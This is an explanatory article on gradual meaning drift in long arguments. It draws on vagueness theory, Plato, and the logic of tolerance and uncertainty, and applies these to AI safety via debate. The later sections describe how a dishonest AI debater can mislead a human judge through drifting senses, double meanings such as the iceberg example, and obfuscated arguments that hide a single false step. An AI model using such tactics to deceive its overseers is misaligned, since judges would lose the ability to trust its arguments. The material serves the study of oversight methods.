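# Gradual meaning drift in long arguments, and why step-by-step checking misses it

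## What is a gradual change of meaning in an argument?

Meaning drift is a fault in long arguments in which a term's meaning changes a little at each step. Each change is too small to look like a mistake, but by the end the term means something that the early steps never supported. (Linguists also use "drift" for changes in words over centuries, but here it refers to one term within one argument.) Philosophers have discussed related faults since antiquity. Meaning drift also matters for debate, an AI safety proposal in which a person checks a long argument between strong AI systems one small piece at a time.

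An invented example makes it concrete. A bank sends money out ten minutes after a customer orders a payment. It wants to convince an outsider that no payment leaves without a person's approval, and its whole case hangs on one sentence: "Our payments are reviewed." The argument has seven nodes, a node being one claim together with the subclaims offered for it. The sentence turns up at every node, and "reviewed" means something slightly different each time:

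1. The bank's software records the payment in a log that staff can open.
2. The software records the payment in a log that staff open every week.
3. Staff read the payment within a week.
4. Staff read it within a day.
5. Staff read it within an hour.
6. Staff read it before the money leaves.
7. A person reads and approves it before the money leaves.

If "reviewed" has the last of these meanings, the conclusion follows. But the bank has shown only that the log exists and that staff can open it. In that sense, a payment counts as "reviewed" even if no one has looked at it.

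Nobody would accept a direct jump from a log that staff can open to a person's approval, but each single step is easier to accept. If staff can open a log, presumably somebody does, and people who open it every week presumably read what is in it. The step that matters most for the money, from "within an hour" to "before the money leaves", looks small because it cuts the time from sixty minutes to ten, a factor of six, just after the bank has cut it from a day to an hour, a factor of twenty-four.

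### Sense, ambiguity and vagueness

Meaning drift is a change in a term's sense made up of many shifts, each too small to look like a fault. A term's sense is what it means at one place in an argument, and can be identified by the cases the term covers there. In one such shift, "reviewed" goes from meaning "read within an hour" to "read before the money leaves". A payment that a clerk read forty minutes after the order, when the money had been gone for half an hour, counts as reviewed in the first sense but not the second.

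Equivocation is the use of one term in two senses where the argument needs a single sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a familiar example: the end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" first means the point where life stops and then the purpose of living. The bank example also contains an equivocation, which anyone can see by comparing its first node with its last.

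Textbook equivocations rely on ambiguity, which differs from vagueness. An ambiguous term has several distinct senses, while a vague term has borderline cases and no clear boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as a term that is ambiguous but not obviously vague, and "bald" as one that seems vague but not ambiguous. Many words are both. "Child" can mean anybody's offspring or only immature offspring, and the second meaning is vague because no birthday clearly ends childhood. The encyclopedia's *Vagueness* gives an argument that exploits the double meaning: no child should work, everybody is somebody's child, therefore nobody should work. A speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning he intended, but he cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. If he draws the line there for a special purpose,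 he has departed from ordinary usage and should say so.

In the bank's argument, "reviewed" resembles both a vague word and an ambiguous one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares the two by the distance between meanings. The exact readings of a vague word are close together, as when "tall" is taken to mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm". The meanings of an ambiguous word are usually far apart, like the two kinds of bat. (That encyclopedia counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity, while the Stanford entries keep them separate, but the distance matters more here than the label.) Any two neighbouring senses of "reviewed" are close, as with a vague word, but the outermost two are so far apart that a dictionary might well list them separately.

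"Reviewed" is also vague in more than one way. To apply a word like "tall", people only have to settle a threshold on a single scale. For "good" or "intelligent", they must also settle which qualities count and how much weight each gets, which some writers call multidimensional vagueness. The bank uses both kinds of vagueness. In the middle of its argument, it shortens a delay from a week to a day to an hour to less than ten minutes. At the two ends, it changes what somebody has to do, from having access to a log, to opening it, to reading it, to approving what is in it. A listener who tracked only the delay would miss the change to "approves".

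A riddle from the Stanford entry on vagueness shows how a shift like this can go unnoticed. If you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? Ordinary usage doesn't settle the question. A speaker could seem to settle it by announcing that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but he would then be talking about something else that only sounds like decapitation. His listeners may miss the switch if they think he is applying what he already knew about the word. The bank's shifts can go unnoticed in the same way, because each can seem like a helpful remark about what "reviewed" involves.

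### The heap

The best-known argument by small steps is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek *soros*, "heap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most historians credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. After 999,999 such conditionals, the argument concludes that a million grains do not make a heap, which is absurd. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and taking one grain away never stops a heap from being a heap, then one grain makes a heap.

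Each conditional seems plausible because of a principle that philosophers, following Crispin Wright, call tolerance, which holds that a small enough difference cannot decide whether a vague term applies. The pattern also occurs outside philosophy. In Dorothy Edgington's example, someone has an unwelcome task, and it never matters whether they do it today or tomorrow.

A sorites argument must meet at least three conditions. It needs a series of values on a scale that decides whether a term applies, such as numbers of grains or heights in centimetres. Neighbouring values must differ very little or not noticeably. The term must also be true of the first value and false of the last. In the version that philosophers call the forced march, a competent speaker goes through the series in order and must say whether the term applies to each value. Having said that one grain is not a heap, she finds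 that she must say the same of two, then of three, and she never reaches a number at which changing her answer seems justified.

The bank's listener is on a march of this sort, but in meaning drift the sense of the word changes while the object stays the same. The heap argument applies one meaning of "heap" to a growing pile. The seven nodes all concern the same payments, handled by the same software and the same staff, rather than a series of slightly different payments.

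A little notation makes the difference exact. Write *F* for the term and *a* for the thing it describes. The heap argument runs

*F*(*a*₁), *F*(*a*₂), *F*(*a*₃), …

with a new pile each time. The bank's argument runs

*F*₁(*a*), *F*₂(*a*), *F*₃(*a*), …

with a new sense each time. In the heap the changing number is in plain view, because every premise mentions it. In the bank's argument the numbers attached to *F* are nowhere on the page. What the listener reads at each node is *F*(*a*), "our payments are reviewed", in identical words.

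This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because some philosophers of vagueness, including Delia Graff Fara, hold that the boundary of a vague word moves as the speaker's interests change. On that view, the boundary of "heap" also moves somewhat during the heap argument. But the pile also grows in that argument, and nothing in the bank's argument corresponds to that growth.

### Two passages in Plato

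The two oldest descriptions of arguments that go wrong by small steps are in Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1914, Socrates explains that a skilled speaker who wants to deceive an audience is more likely to escape detection by moving from a thing to its opposite "by small steps" than by large ones (262a). He adds that people form false opinions because the error "slips in through some resemblances". The bank's argument fits this description well. Each sense of "reviewed" resembles the one before it, but the last is close to the opposite of the first, since a payment that nobody has ever looked at counts as reviewed in the last sense and not in the first.

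Moore (2013), in *Deception and Knowledge in the Phaedrus*, argues that Socrates uses this trick on Phaedrus while describing it. Phaedrus starts out believing that a speaker needs to know only what his audience thinks. Socrates' first two questions fit that belief, because Phaedrus can take "small steps" to mean steps that look small to the listener. Socrates then asks whether a deceiver must discern the likenesses and differences in what there is. Phaedrus agrees, still thinking of what listeners take to be alike. By the sixth question, Socrates is talking openly about what each thing really is, and Phaedrus has accepted the opposite of his original belief without being given a reason. Moore points out that the argument is invalid, because a deceiver can succeed by knowing only what his audience believes.

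Moore also thinks that Socrates did this on purpose, so that Phaedrus would later notice how easily he had given way. This is harder to establish, because Socrates never tells Phaedrus that he has fooled him. The passage is also not quite a pure example of drift. On Moore's analysis, the decisive swap happens at the third question, with ambiguous wording on either side to hide it, whereas the change in the bank example is spread over six steps.

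The other passage is a listener's complaint. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates has been arguing that philosophers should rule, and Adeimantus interrupts (487b–c). He says that nobody can answer Socrates, but his listeners feel that he leads them slightly astray at each question because they are unskilled at this sort of exchange, that "these littles accumulate", and that at the end all their former notions are upside down. He compares them to weak players of draughts whom a stronger player slowly shuts in until they cannot move. The listeners, he says, likewise run out of replies in a game played with words, "and yet all the time they are in the right".

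Adeimantus does not claim that any word has changed its meaning. His complaint would apply equally well to a heap argument, or sorites, which philosophers also call a "little-by-little argument". It would also apply to a sound argument with an unwelcome conclusion, since people who lose every exchange and still feel that they are right are sometimes wrong. His protest has some weight because he brings in a fact from outside the argument. He says that he cannot fault Socrates at any step, but he can see that most people who make philosophy their life's work turn out strange or useless. Similarly, someone who knew that one payment had left the bank without approval would know that the conclusion was false but still be unable to name the step that went wrong.

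### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The honest debater defends the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defends a worse one. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues hope is true but treat as an empirical question.

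Their example is a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, and she does not need to hear about beaches or the weather in February. The debaters pursue only the line of argument that decides the answer, until they reach a statement she can judge correctly. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in their *Writeup* of research at OpenAI in late 2019, also had in mind a judge who gets correct and helpful answers from experts without being an expert in their field.

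Any such debate has an underlying argument tree, made up of a claim, the subclaims that support it, and the further subclaims that support those. The full tree may be far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through it, because each new round is about only one disputed subclaim from the round before. This rule is called recursion. A long sequential argument can take this form too. A debater states what the first half establishes, and the two sides choose which half to examine more closely.

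Irving and colleagues show how this works with a count of prime numbers, which is easy to follow with small figures. There are 25 primes up to 100, and 15 of them are no greater than 50. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26, and gives the correct figure of 15 for the lower half. This commits her to 11 primes in the upper half, but there are only 10, so her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice has to divide it again, Bob again points to the part with the false count, and after about seven halvings they disagree about a single number. Apart from adding and subtracting, the judge only has to test whether that number is prime, so she can catch the error without doing the full count herself. This works because a false total always leaves a false count in at least one of the halves, and because "prime" means the same thing in every round.

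Suppose the bank's claim is debated in this way, and in reality nobody looks at most of the payments. The dishonest debater defends the claim that no payment leaves without a person's approval, and offers the seven nodes in support. The honest debater has to choose which node to dispute. Say it picks the one where "reviewed" means "read within a day". The next round covers only that node, which the dishonest debater supports with "read within a week". The judge hears about staff numbers and backlogs and decides whether a team that reads its payments within a week can fairly be said to read them within a day. Judging each node by itself, without comparing it with distant nodes, is called local checking. The ruling on this one node settles the debate, although the accessible log and the person's approval are both elsewhere in the tree.

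## How can every step be acceptable and the conclusion still not follow?

Each step in the bank's argument swaps one sense of "reviewed" for another that seems close enough. The conclusion can still fail to follow because "means nearly the same as" is not transitive, which means that it does not always carry over along a chain. "Older than" is transitive: if Ann is older than Bob and Bob is older than Carl, then Ann is older than Carl. "Means exactly the same as" is also transitive, so a thousand exact paraphrases in a row do no harm.

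Duncan Luce illustrated the point in 1956 with a cup of coffee. A person may not care whether it has 100 or 101 grains of sugar in it, or 101 or 102, and so on up to 4,999 or 5,000, but probably does care whether it has 100 or 5,000. Luce's explanation, which van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness, tolerance and non-transitive entailment*, takes over, is a margin of error. Give each item *x* a number *f*(*x*), such as its height, and call two items similar when their numbers differ by no more than a small margin ε:

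*x* ∼ *y* exactly when |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ ε

If people count as similar in height when they differ by no more than 2 cm, someone 180 cm tall is similar to someone 178.5 cm tall, who is similar to someone 177 cm tall. But the first and last differ by 3 cm, so they are not similar. Similarity is transitive only when the allowed difference is zero.

The senses of many words, including "reviewed", don't lie on a single scale, but small shifts in meaning can still add up to a large one. It is enough that every sense is similar to itself, that if one sense is similar to another then the reverse is also true, and that a chain of similar senses can link two that are not similar.

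Philosophers of vagueness largely agree up to this point, but they disagree about what goes wrong when somebody reasons along such a series anyway, as in the heap argument. Cobreros, Egre and colleagues (2010) point out in *Tolerance and mixed consequence in a super/sub-valuationist setting* that classical logic lets a reasoner join the small inferences into one long argument.

The theories that follow are about applying one word to a row of objects, whereas in meaning drift the object stays the same and the word's sense changes. We can still apply them by treating the seven senses of "reviewed" as the objects and asking whether each is a fair reading of the word as the bank first used it. Sense 1 is fair, sense 7 is not, and neighbouring senses differ very little, so "fair reading" is vague in the same way as "heap".

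### Valid steps that do not join up

Most solutions to the heap puzzle give up the principle of tolerance. Van Rooij proposed keeping tolerance and giving up the assumption that valid steps always add up to a valid argument. *Tolerant, classical, strict* (Cobreros, Egré, van Rooij and colleagues, 2012) develops this solution in full.

They ask the reader to imagine John, who has to draw the best sharp line he can between the tall and the not-tall people in a group. Afterwards somebody points to one person at a time and asks John whether that person is tall, and he is free to correct himself. If the person stands just outside his line but looks as tall as somebody just inside it, John may well say yes. That gives three standards of truth for a word *P*:

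- *P* is classically true of an item if the item lies inside the line.
- *P* is tolerantly true of an item if at least one item similar to it lies inside the line.
- *P* is strictly true of an item if every item similar to it lies inside the line.

Suppose that each of the seven senses is similar to itself and its immediate neighbours, and that only senses 1 to 3 count as fair readings.

| Sense | Similar to | Classically fair | Strictly fair | Tolerantly fair |
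|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | no | no | yes |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | no | no | no |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | no | no | no |
| 7 | 6, 7 | no | no | no |

Sense 3 is inside the line but is not strictly fair, because its neighbour, sense 4, is outside. Sense 4 is tolerantly fair only because it is next to sense 3. These two are the borderline cases, and under the theory one can tolerantly say of either both that it is a fair reading and that it isn't.

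An argument is valid in the ordinary sense if true premises always give a true conclusion. For vague words, Cobreros and colleagues prefer strict-to-tolerant consequence, which requires the conclusion to be at least tolerantly true whenever all the premises are strictly true. The single step "sense *x* is fair, *y* is similar to *x*, so sense *y* is fair" always passes this test. If *x* is strictly fair, everything similar to it is on the fair side of the line, including *y*, so *y* is at least tolerantly fair.

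There is even some slack, because *y* is then classically fair, which is more than the test demands. The slack pays for one more step. Start from sense 2, which is strictly fair. It follows that sense 3 is inside the line, and from this it follows that sense 4 is tolerantly fair. A third step leads to sense 5, which is not fair by any of the three standards. From sense 2, then, one can join two steps but not three. (From sense 1, three steps end at sense 4, which is still tolerantly fair, but that is luck. Had the line fallen after sense 2, the same three steps would have gone too far.)

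The limit of two steps comes from the definitions, so it doesn't show that two shifts of meaning are safe in general. If the conclusion must be classically true, rather than tolerantly true, the argument is valid for only one step.

On this account every step is valid, including the step from sense 4 to sense 5. But a valid step guarantees its conclusion, even to the lower standard, only when its premise is strictly true, and "sense 4 is fair" is not strictly true. The mistake is to use a conclusion that met only the lower standard as a premise, which has to meet the higher one. *Vagueness, truth and permissive consequence* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2015) quotes the philosopher Nicholas Smith's comparison with building codes, which set stricter requirements for foundations than for the storeys above them.

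The principle of tolerance can itself cause the same problem. The principle that a small change of sense never turns a fair reading into an unfair one is tolerantly true. Taken strictly, it makes a much stronger claim: if a sense is even tolerantly fair, its neighbours are strictly fair. Sense 4 would then make sense 5 strictly fair, sense 5 would do the same for sense 6, and the bank's conclusion would follow. If a listener agrees early on that small changes of wording don't matter, and means this as a firm premise for the whole argument, he has already conceded that conclusion.

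Van Rooij also uses these definitions to describe how a meaning can move. Contextualists, such as Fara, think that the boundary of a vague word moves. In van Rooij's terms, whatever was tolerantly true at one step becomes classically true at the next. In the seven-sense model, somebody who accepts sense 4 and treats the matter as settled has moved the line to just after sense 4, so sense 5 is now tolerantly fair. After two more such moves, sense 7 is tolerantly fair too, although nobody has stretched the word by more than one place at a time.

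One contextualist definition of similarity blocks this drift by comparing things through a fixed third item. For example, two senses count as similar relative to sense 1 only if both are similar to sense 1. This relation is transitive as long as the reference point stays fixed. If sense 2 is similar to sense 1 but sense 3 is not, the chain stops at sense 2. This creates a sharp break between senses 2 and 3, even though they are as alike as any other pair of neighbours. That break is awkward in a theory of what vague words mean, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to keep a word's meaning fixed.

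Michael Dummett raised the main objection to non-transitive logic long before Cobreros and colleagues wrote. He argued that proving something means chaining inferences, so a relation that does not allow chaining cannot be what we mean by "follows from". Cobreros and colleagues answer with a proof system that tags every sentence as strict, classical or tolerant and has rules for tracking the tags. They also point out in the 2015 paper that little is lost, because chaining remains safe as long as each conclusion is strictly true, and their logic agrees with classical logic for precise vocabulary, which covers large parts of science.

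These replies work against Dummett, since there clearly can be proofs in such a logic. But Cobreros and colleagues admit that, in practice, the theory has no general way of telling which sentences are strictly true and which are only tolerantly true. They advise making sure that a conclusion is robust before using it as a new premise. They add that ordinary logic carries a similar risk. "Aristotle is a merchant; if Aristotle is a merchant, then Plato is a slave; so Plato is a slave" is valid only if the names and the other words keep their meanings throughout. The comparison is fair, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about drift, because they already doubt that words keep their meanings throughout an argument.

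### Small doubts that add up

Each step may be slightly less than true, and the shortfalls may accumulate. The mathematics behind this idea comes from probability. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) introduces it with a student called John, who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the week's logic lecture. Bright then tells John that he is not lecturing, so John concludes that Dullard is. If John is not certain of either premise, how sure can he be of the conclusion?

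Call the uncertainty of a claim, *u*, one minus its probability. If the premises *A*₁ to *A*ₙ together entail the conclusion *C*, then

*u*(*C*) ≤ *u*(*A*₁) + *u*(*A*₂) + … + *u*(*A*ₙ)

A conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If John is 99% sure of the notice and 99% sure of Bright, he must be at least 98% sure that he is missing Dullard. Edgington explains why with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise inside it. The matches measure 1.7 together, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, two claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 must both be true with probability at least 0.7. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of premises.

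She credits Ernest Adams with seeing why this bound matters. Adams and Levine infer that when every premise is nearly certain, a conclusion can be very doubtful only if it depends on many premises. A lottery is the extreme case. With a million tickets and one winner, the premise "ticket 1 won't win" has an uncertainty of one in a million, as does the same premise about each other ticket. These uncertainties add up to 1, and the conclusion that no ticket will win is certainly false.

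If an argument has sixty premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, the only guarantee is that the conclusion's uncertainty is no more than their sum, 1.2. Since uncertainty can't exceed 1 anyway, this guarantees nothing about the conclusion. That is the worst case. If the sixty doubts are independent, the probability that all the premises are true is about 30%. If the premises are either all true or all false, it is 98%. Someone who knows only that each step is 98% certain can't tell which case applies.

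We can also use the bound to reason back from a false conclusion to the steps that led to it. The bank's argument has six shifts of meaning. If its first node is certainly true and its conclusion certainly false, the doubts about the shifts must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be one in six or more. An attentive listener might well notice that shift. If the bank spread the same change over sixty shifts, the largest doubt might be only one in sixty, which is under 2%.

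This also explains how Adeimantus could consistently disbelieve Socrates' conclusion even though he could not fault any single question. The careful author in the paradox of the preface is in the same position. She believes every sentence in her book but also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake.

Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, examines how Edgington extended this idea from doubts about facts to vagueness. Edgington gives each borderline claim a verity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the claim is to clear truth, and verities obey the same rules as probabilities. If Tim and Tek are both borderline tall and Tim is slightly taller, then "Tek is tall" comes close to clear truth once we decide to count Tim as tall. Each conditional in a heap argument likewise has a verity just under 1. Adams's bound applies to these shortfalls from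 1, so enough of them can lead a valid argument to a plainly false conclusion.

One can also measure drift by counting how many of its original cases a term still covers. Suppose a term starts out covering 1,000 payments, each step keeps 95% of those still covered, and lost payments do not come back. After 14 steps the term covers fewer than half of the original payments, and after 60 it covers about 46. Yet at every step one could truthfully say that the term means nearly what it meant one step earlier.

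Keefe objects that the heap argument also has a short form, which replaces the thousands of separate conditionals with one general premise, such as "if someone is tall, then anyone a hundredth of an inch shorter is tall too". On Edgington's account this premise has a verity of 0, the lowest possible, but people find it just as convincing as the separate conditionals. So near-truth cannot explain why it convinces them. Edgington replies that the long form is the basic one, and that we understand the general premise through its instances. Keefe disagrees. She says that nobody has ever considered the 237th conditional by itself, and that we accept it because we already accept the general idea that a hundredth of an inch is too little to matter.

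For meaning drift, the force of this objection probably depends on the argument. The bank's shifts differ in kind, so a listener has to weigh each one separately, as Edgington's account supposes. A listener who faces sixty shifts that all look alike will eventually stop weighing them and adopt a general policy of letting small changes pass, which fits Keefe's description better than Edgington's.

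Another objection is that Edgington never explained where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven (2017) raise this objection and try to answer it by deriving verities from how concepts are positioned relative to each other in a space of possible meanings. But until someone can measure a verity, figures such as 0.02 or 95% for a step in a real argument are only illustrations.

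### One false step that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries and that we cannot know where they are. On this view, some exact number of grains makes a heap, and one grain fewer does not. If the boundary among the seven senses falls after sense 3, the step from sense 3 to sense 4 is false. The other five steps are true, so the argument fails for an ordinary reason, which is that it has a false premise.

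To explain why nobody can find the false premise, Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, replaces tolerance with a weaker principle, which van Rooij states as follows: if *x* is known to be *P* and *y* is similar to *x*, then *y* is in fact *P*. Knowledge needs a margin of safety. If anyone knew that sense 3 was a fair reading, sense 4 would have to be fair too, and it isn't. So nobody knows that sense 3 is fair, although it is, and nobody can identify the step from sense 3 to sense 4 as the one that leads from a fair reading to an unfair one. Only senses 1 and 2 lie far enough inside the boundary for anyone to know they are fair. The same two senses were strictly fair in the earlier model, although the two theories explain this quite differently.

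Many people find the sharp boundary hard to believe. *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2022) discusses what Smith calls the jolt problem, in which two almost identical items get opposite truth values. Smith thinks small differences between things should make only small differences in truth. Charles Sanders Peirce raised an older objection in a 1902 dictionary entry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that a vague statement is uncertain because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because of anyone's ignorance.

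Williamson's weaker principle is part of the answer. It is true on his theory and easy to confuse with tolerance, so it explains why tolerance is appealing without implying that it is true. An epistemicist can add that the jolt is a change in truth value that no speaker could notice. The principle doesn't explain how people's loose use of "reviewed" could have fixed a boundary after sense 3 rather than after sense 4, and that seems to be the weakest part of the view. But someone checking an argument doesn't have to settle whether there is a boundary, because one he can't discover leaves him with the same practical difficulty as none at all.

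### Some step fails, but no particular one

Supervaluationists agree with Peirce that usage leaves the boundary open. They call each way of making a word precise a precisification, and count it as admissible if it respects what is already settled. An admissible precisification of "tall" cannot, for instance, count one person as tall and a taller person as not tall. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every admissible precisification.

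Suppose that usage allows the line for "fair reading" to fall after sense 2, 3, 4 or 5. Wherever it falls, the step across it is false, so it is supertrue that some step fails. A line after sense 2 breaks the step to sense 3, a line after sense 3 breaks the step to sense 4, and so on. Four of the six steps therefore fail on one precisification each and hold on the other three. Since none of them fails on every precisification, nobody can truly say which step is the faulty one, and a listener who can't name it hasn't overlooked anything.

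The figures also fit the account based on degrees of truth. If the four precisifications count equally, each of the four doubtful steps is a quarter short of fully true. Together the shortfalls total 1, which is just enough for the conclusion to be completely false.

Van Rooij thinks this has a logical drawback. In classical logic, if "*A* or *B*" is true, then at least one of *A* and *B* is true. Here "the line falls after sense 2, 3, 4 or 5" is supertrue, but none of the four possibilities is. He notes that Kit Fine and Keefe, who defend the theory, accept this result and think there is a good reason for it. Given their picture of vagueness, the result is not so strange. If usage determines only that the line must fall somewhere in a certain stretch, a true description of usage shouldn't place it more precisely.

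Dummett's deeper objection was that the theory assumes we could always draw a sharp line if we took the trouble, whereas vagueness exists because we couldn't draw one even if we wanted to. This is a serious problem for words like "red", which we apply by looking, but less serious for "reviewed". A bank can define a payment as reviewed only if a named person has approved it before the money leaves, though this may be stricter than ordinary usage.

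### What to look for

Under any of these accounts, it may be impossible to identify a single step where a long argument goes wrong. Depending on the account, every step is valid, many steps are slightly less than fully true, one step is false but nobody can tell which, or there is no fact about which one is false. An opponent's failure to point to a bad step is therefore weak evidence that the argument is good, and if a debate rule makes the honest debater pick one bad node, there may be no such node to pick.

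If strict-tolerant logic is right, a checker should also look closely wherever the argument reuses a conclusion as a premise. The checker can ask whether that conclusion would still be acceptable if the term's meaning shifted one step further in the same direction. If the conclusion is barely acceptable now, it may be good enough to end an argument, but no further step should depend on it.

On the account in terms of degrees, an argument's length is a warning sign. A checker should count the steps and keep a running total of her doubts, including those too small to mention. Once the total nears 1, her approval of the individual steps no longer supports the conclusion, and she needs an independent reason to believe it.

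An epistemicist would tell someone checking the argument to keep a safe distance from the term's boundary, relying on a reading of the term only if slightly different readings would serve as well. She also shouldn't wait for proof of which shift was false before she stops trusting the argument.

She can take a more direct method from supervaluationism and hold one exact meaning of "reviewed" fixed from the first node to the last. With the first sense, the bank's evidence supports its opening claim, but the conclusion doesn't follow. With the last sense, the conclusion follows, but the evidence no longer supports the opening claim. With a meaning in between, such as "read within a day", the evidence doesn't support the opening claim and the conclusion doesn't follow from it either. The bank may object each time that it meant something slightly different, but it would then have to name one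 exact meaning on which the whole argument holds, and there isn't one.

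## How does gradual drift differ from a double meaning or a hidden mistake?

Meaning drift is one of several faults that can leave a judge sure that a long argument is wrong but unable to name a bad step. When OpenAI researchers had people debate physics questions in 2019 and 2020, they came across two others, a phrase with a double meaning and a mistake that neither debater could find. They also used a counting example to work out how a debater could divide one large falsehood among many small claims. Telling these faults apart matters because the researchers believed they had a remedy for double meanings but had none for mistakes that nobody can find.

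### The iceberg with two meanings

Barnes and colleagues had two people who understood a physics question stand in for AI systems and debate it before a judge who did not understand it. Each argument was limited to 250 characters. In early debates with few rules, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or changed the subject. Recursion, which limits each round to one disputed subclaim, was a response to this. But separating a claim from its argument removes context that helped fix its meaning, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

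Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a conclusion Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. X has two senses: X₁, which is true but doesn't imply Y, and X₂, which implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes X, the dishonest one replies that he meant X₁. If the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y, the dishonest one relies on X₂. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

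In the debate where they noticed the problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

Some invented figures show what goes wrong. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so a 900-gram iceberg displaces 900 cm³, ignoring the weight of the air. While the bubble is sealed, 700 cm³ of ice and 200 cm³ of air might lie below the surface. When the air escapes, water fills the hole, and the iceberg sinks until 900 cm³ of ice lie below the surface. It still displaces 900 cm³, so the water level doesn't change.

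| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | If it did, would the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air together | No, it is 900 cm³ before and after | Yes |
| The ice alone | Yes, from 700 to 900 cm³ | No, because the ice only takes the place of the air |

The dishonest debater can answer either objection with a reply that is correct physics on its own. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater says he was talking about the ice. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater says he meant the whole iceberg, and that a larger total displacement must raise the water.

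To expose the dishonest debater, the honest one has to explain that the argument higher up needed the total displacement to increase, and that the dishonest debater is now defending only the displacement of the ice. This explanation uses much of a 250-character allowance, and the judge has to keep two parts of the debate in mind to follow it. Barnes and colleagues found that it did not work reliably. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that someone who sees the phrase in one context can easily read it one way and never realise that this conflicts with its use in another.

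Asking "with the air or without it?" would settle this case, but "the displacement due to the iceberg" has other readings. It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. It could also include displaced air. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force that remains after the surrounding air has buoyed the iceberg up. If explaining a phrase fully takes more text than the judge can read, at least two readings will remain, and the dishonest debater can choose between them. The judge can't rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters do it too.

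A debater can exploit a double meaning even when counting primes. In a sample debate, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 in the lower group. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left. Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination as a remedy, in which the honest debater questions a saved copy of the opponent that has no access to the later debate.

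### A mistake that neither debater can find

The other fault from the physics debates doesn't need ambiguous words. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for false answers with only a few wrong steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong, and the argument is too long to search.

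To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer. Then he supports both claims in the same way, and so on down the argument tree.

A toy version shows why this works. Let *F* be the false answer, and let *A* be "the coin in this closed box shows heads". The dishonest debater claims:

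1. *A*.
2. If *A*, then *F*.

If the coin shows tails, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, because logicians count "if *A*, then *F*" as true whenever *A* is false. If it shows heads, claim 2 is false, because *A* is true and *F* is not. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which without opening the box.

The next level uses more closed boxes. To support claim 1, the debater takes a second coin, *B*, and claims "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*". He supports claim 2 the same way with a third coin. Barnes and Christiano check the cases and find that exactly one of the four claims is now false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels, there are 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree, and still only one is false. A judge who checks one of them at random will almost certainly find it true.

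A judge would not accept a coin as evidence about physics, so a real obfuscated argument needs subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two very large primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is not prime, without revealing its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. He chooses *X* so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true.

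The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but choosing the right one to attack is as hard as factoring the number. The smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so someone who could reliably tell which half of a range contained a factor could find it by repeated halving, in about a thousand steps. If neither debater can factor the number, neither can choose the right half every time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says of obfuscated arguments in general that the opponent "can do no better than random guessing".

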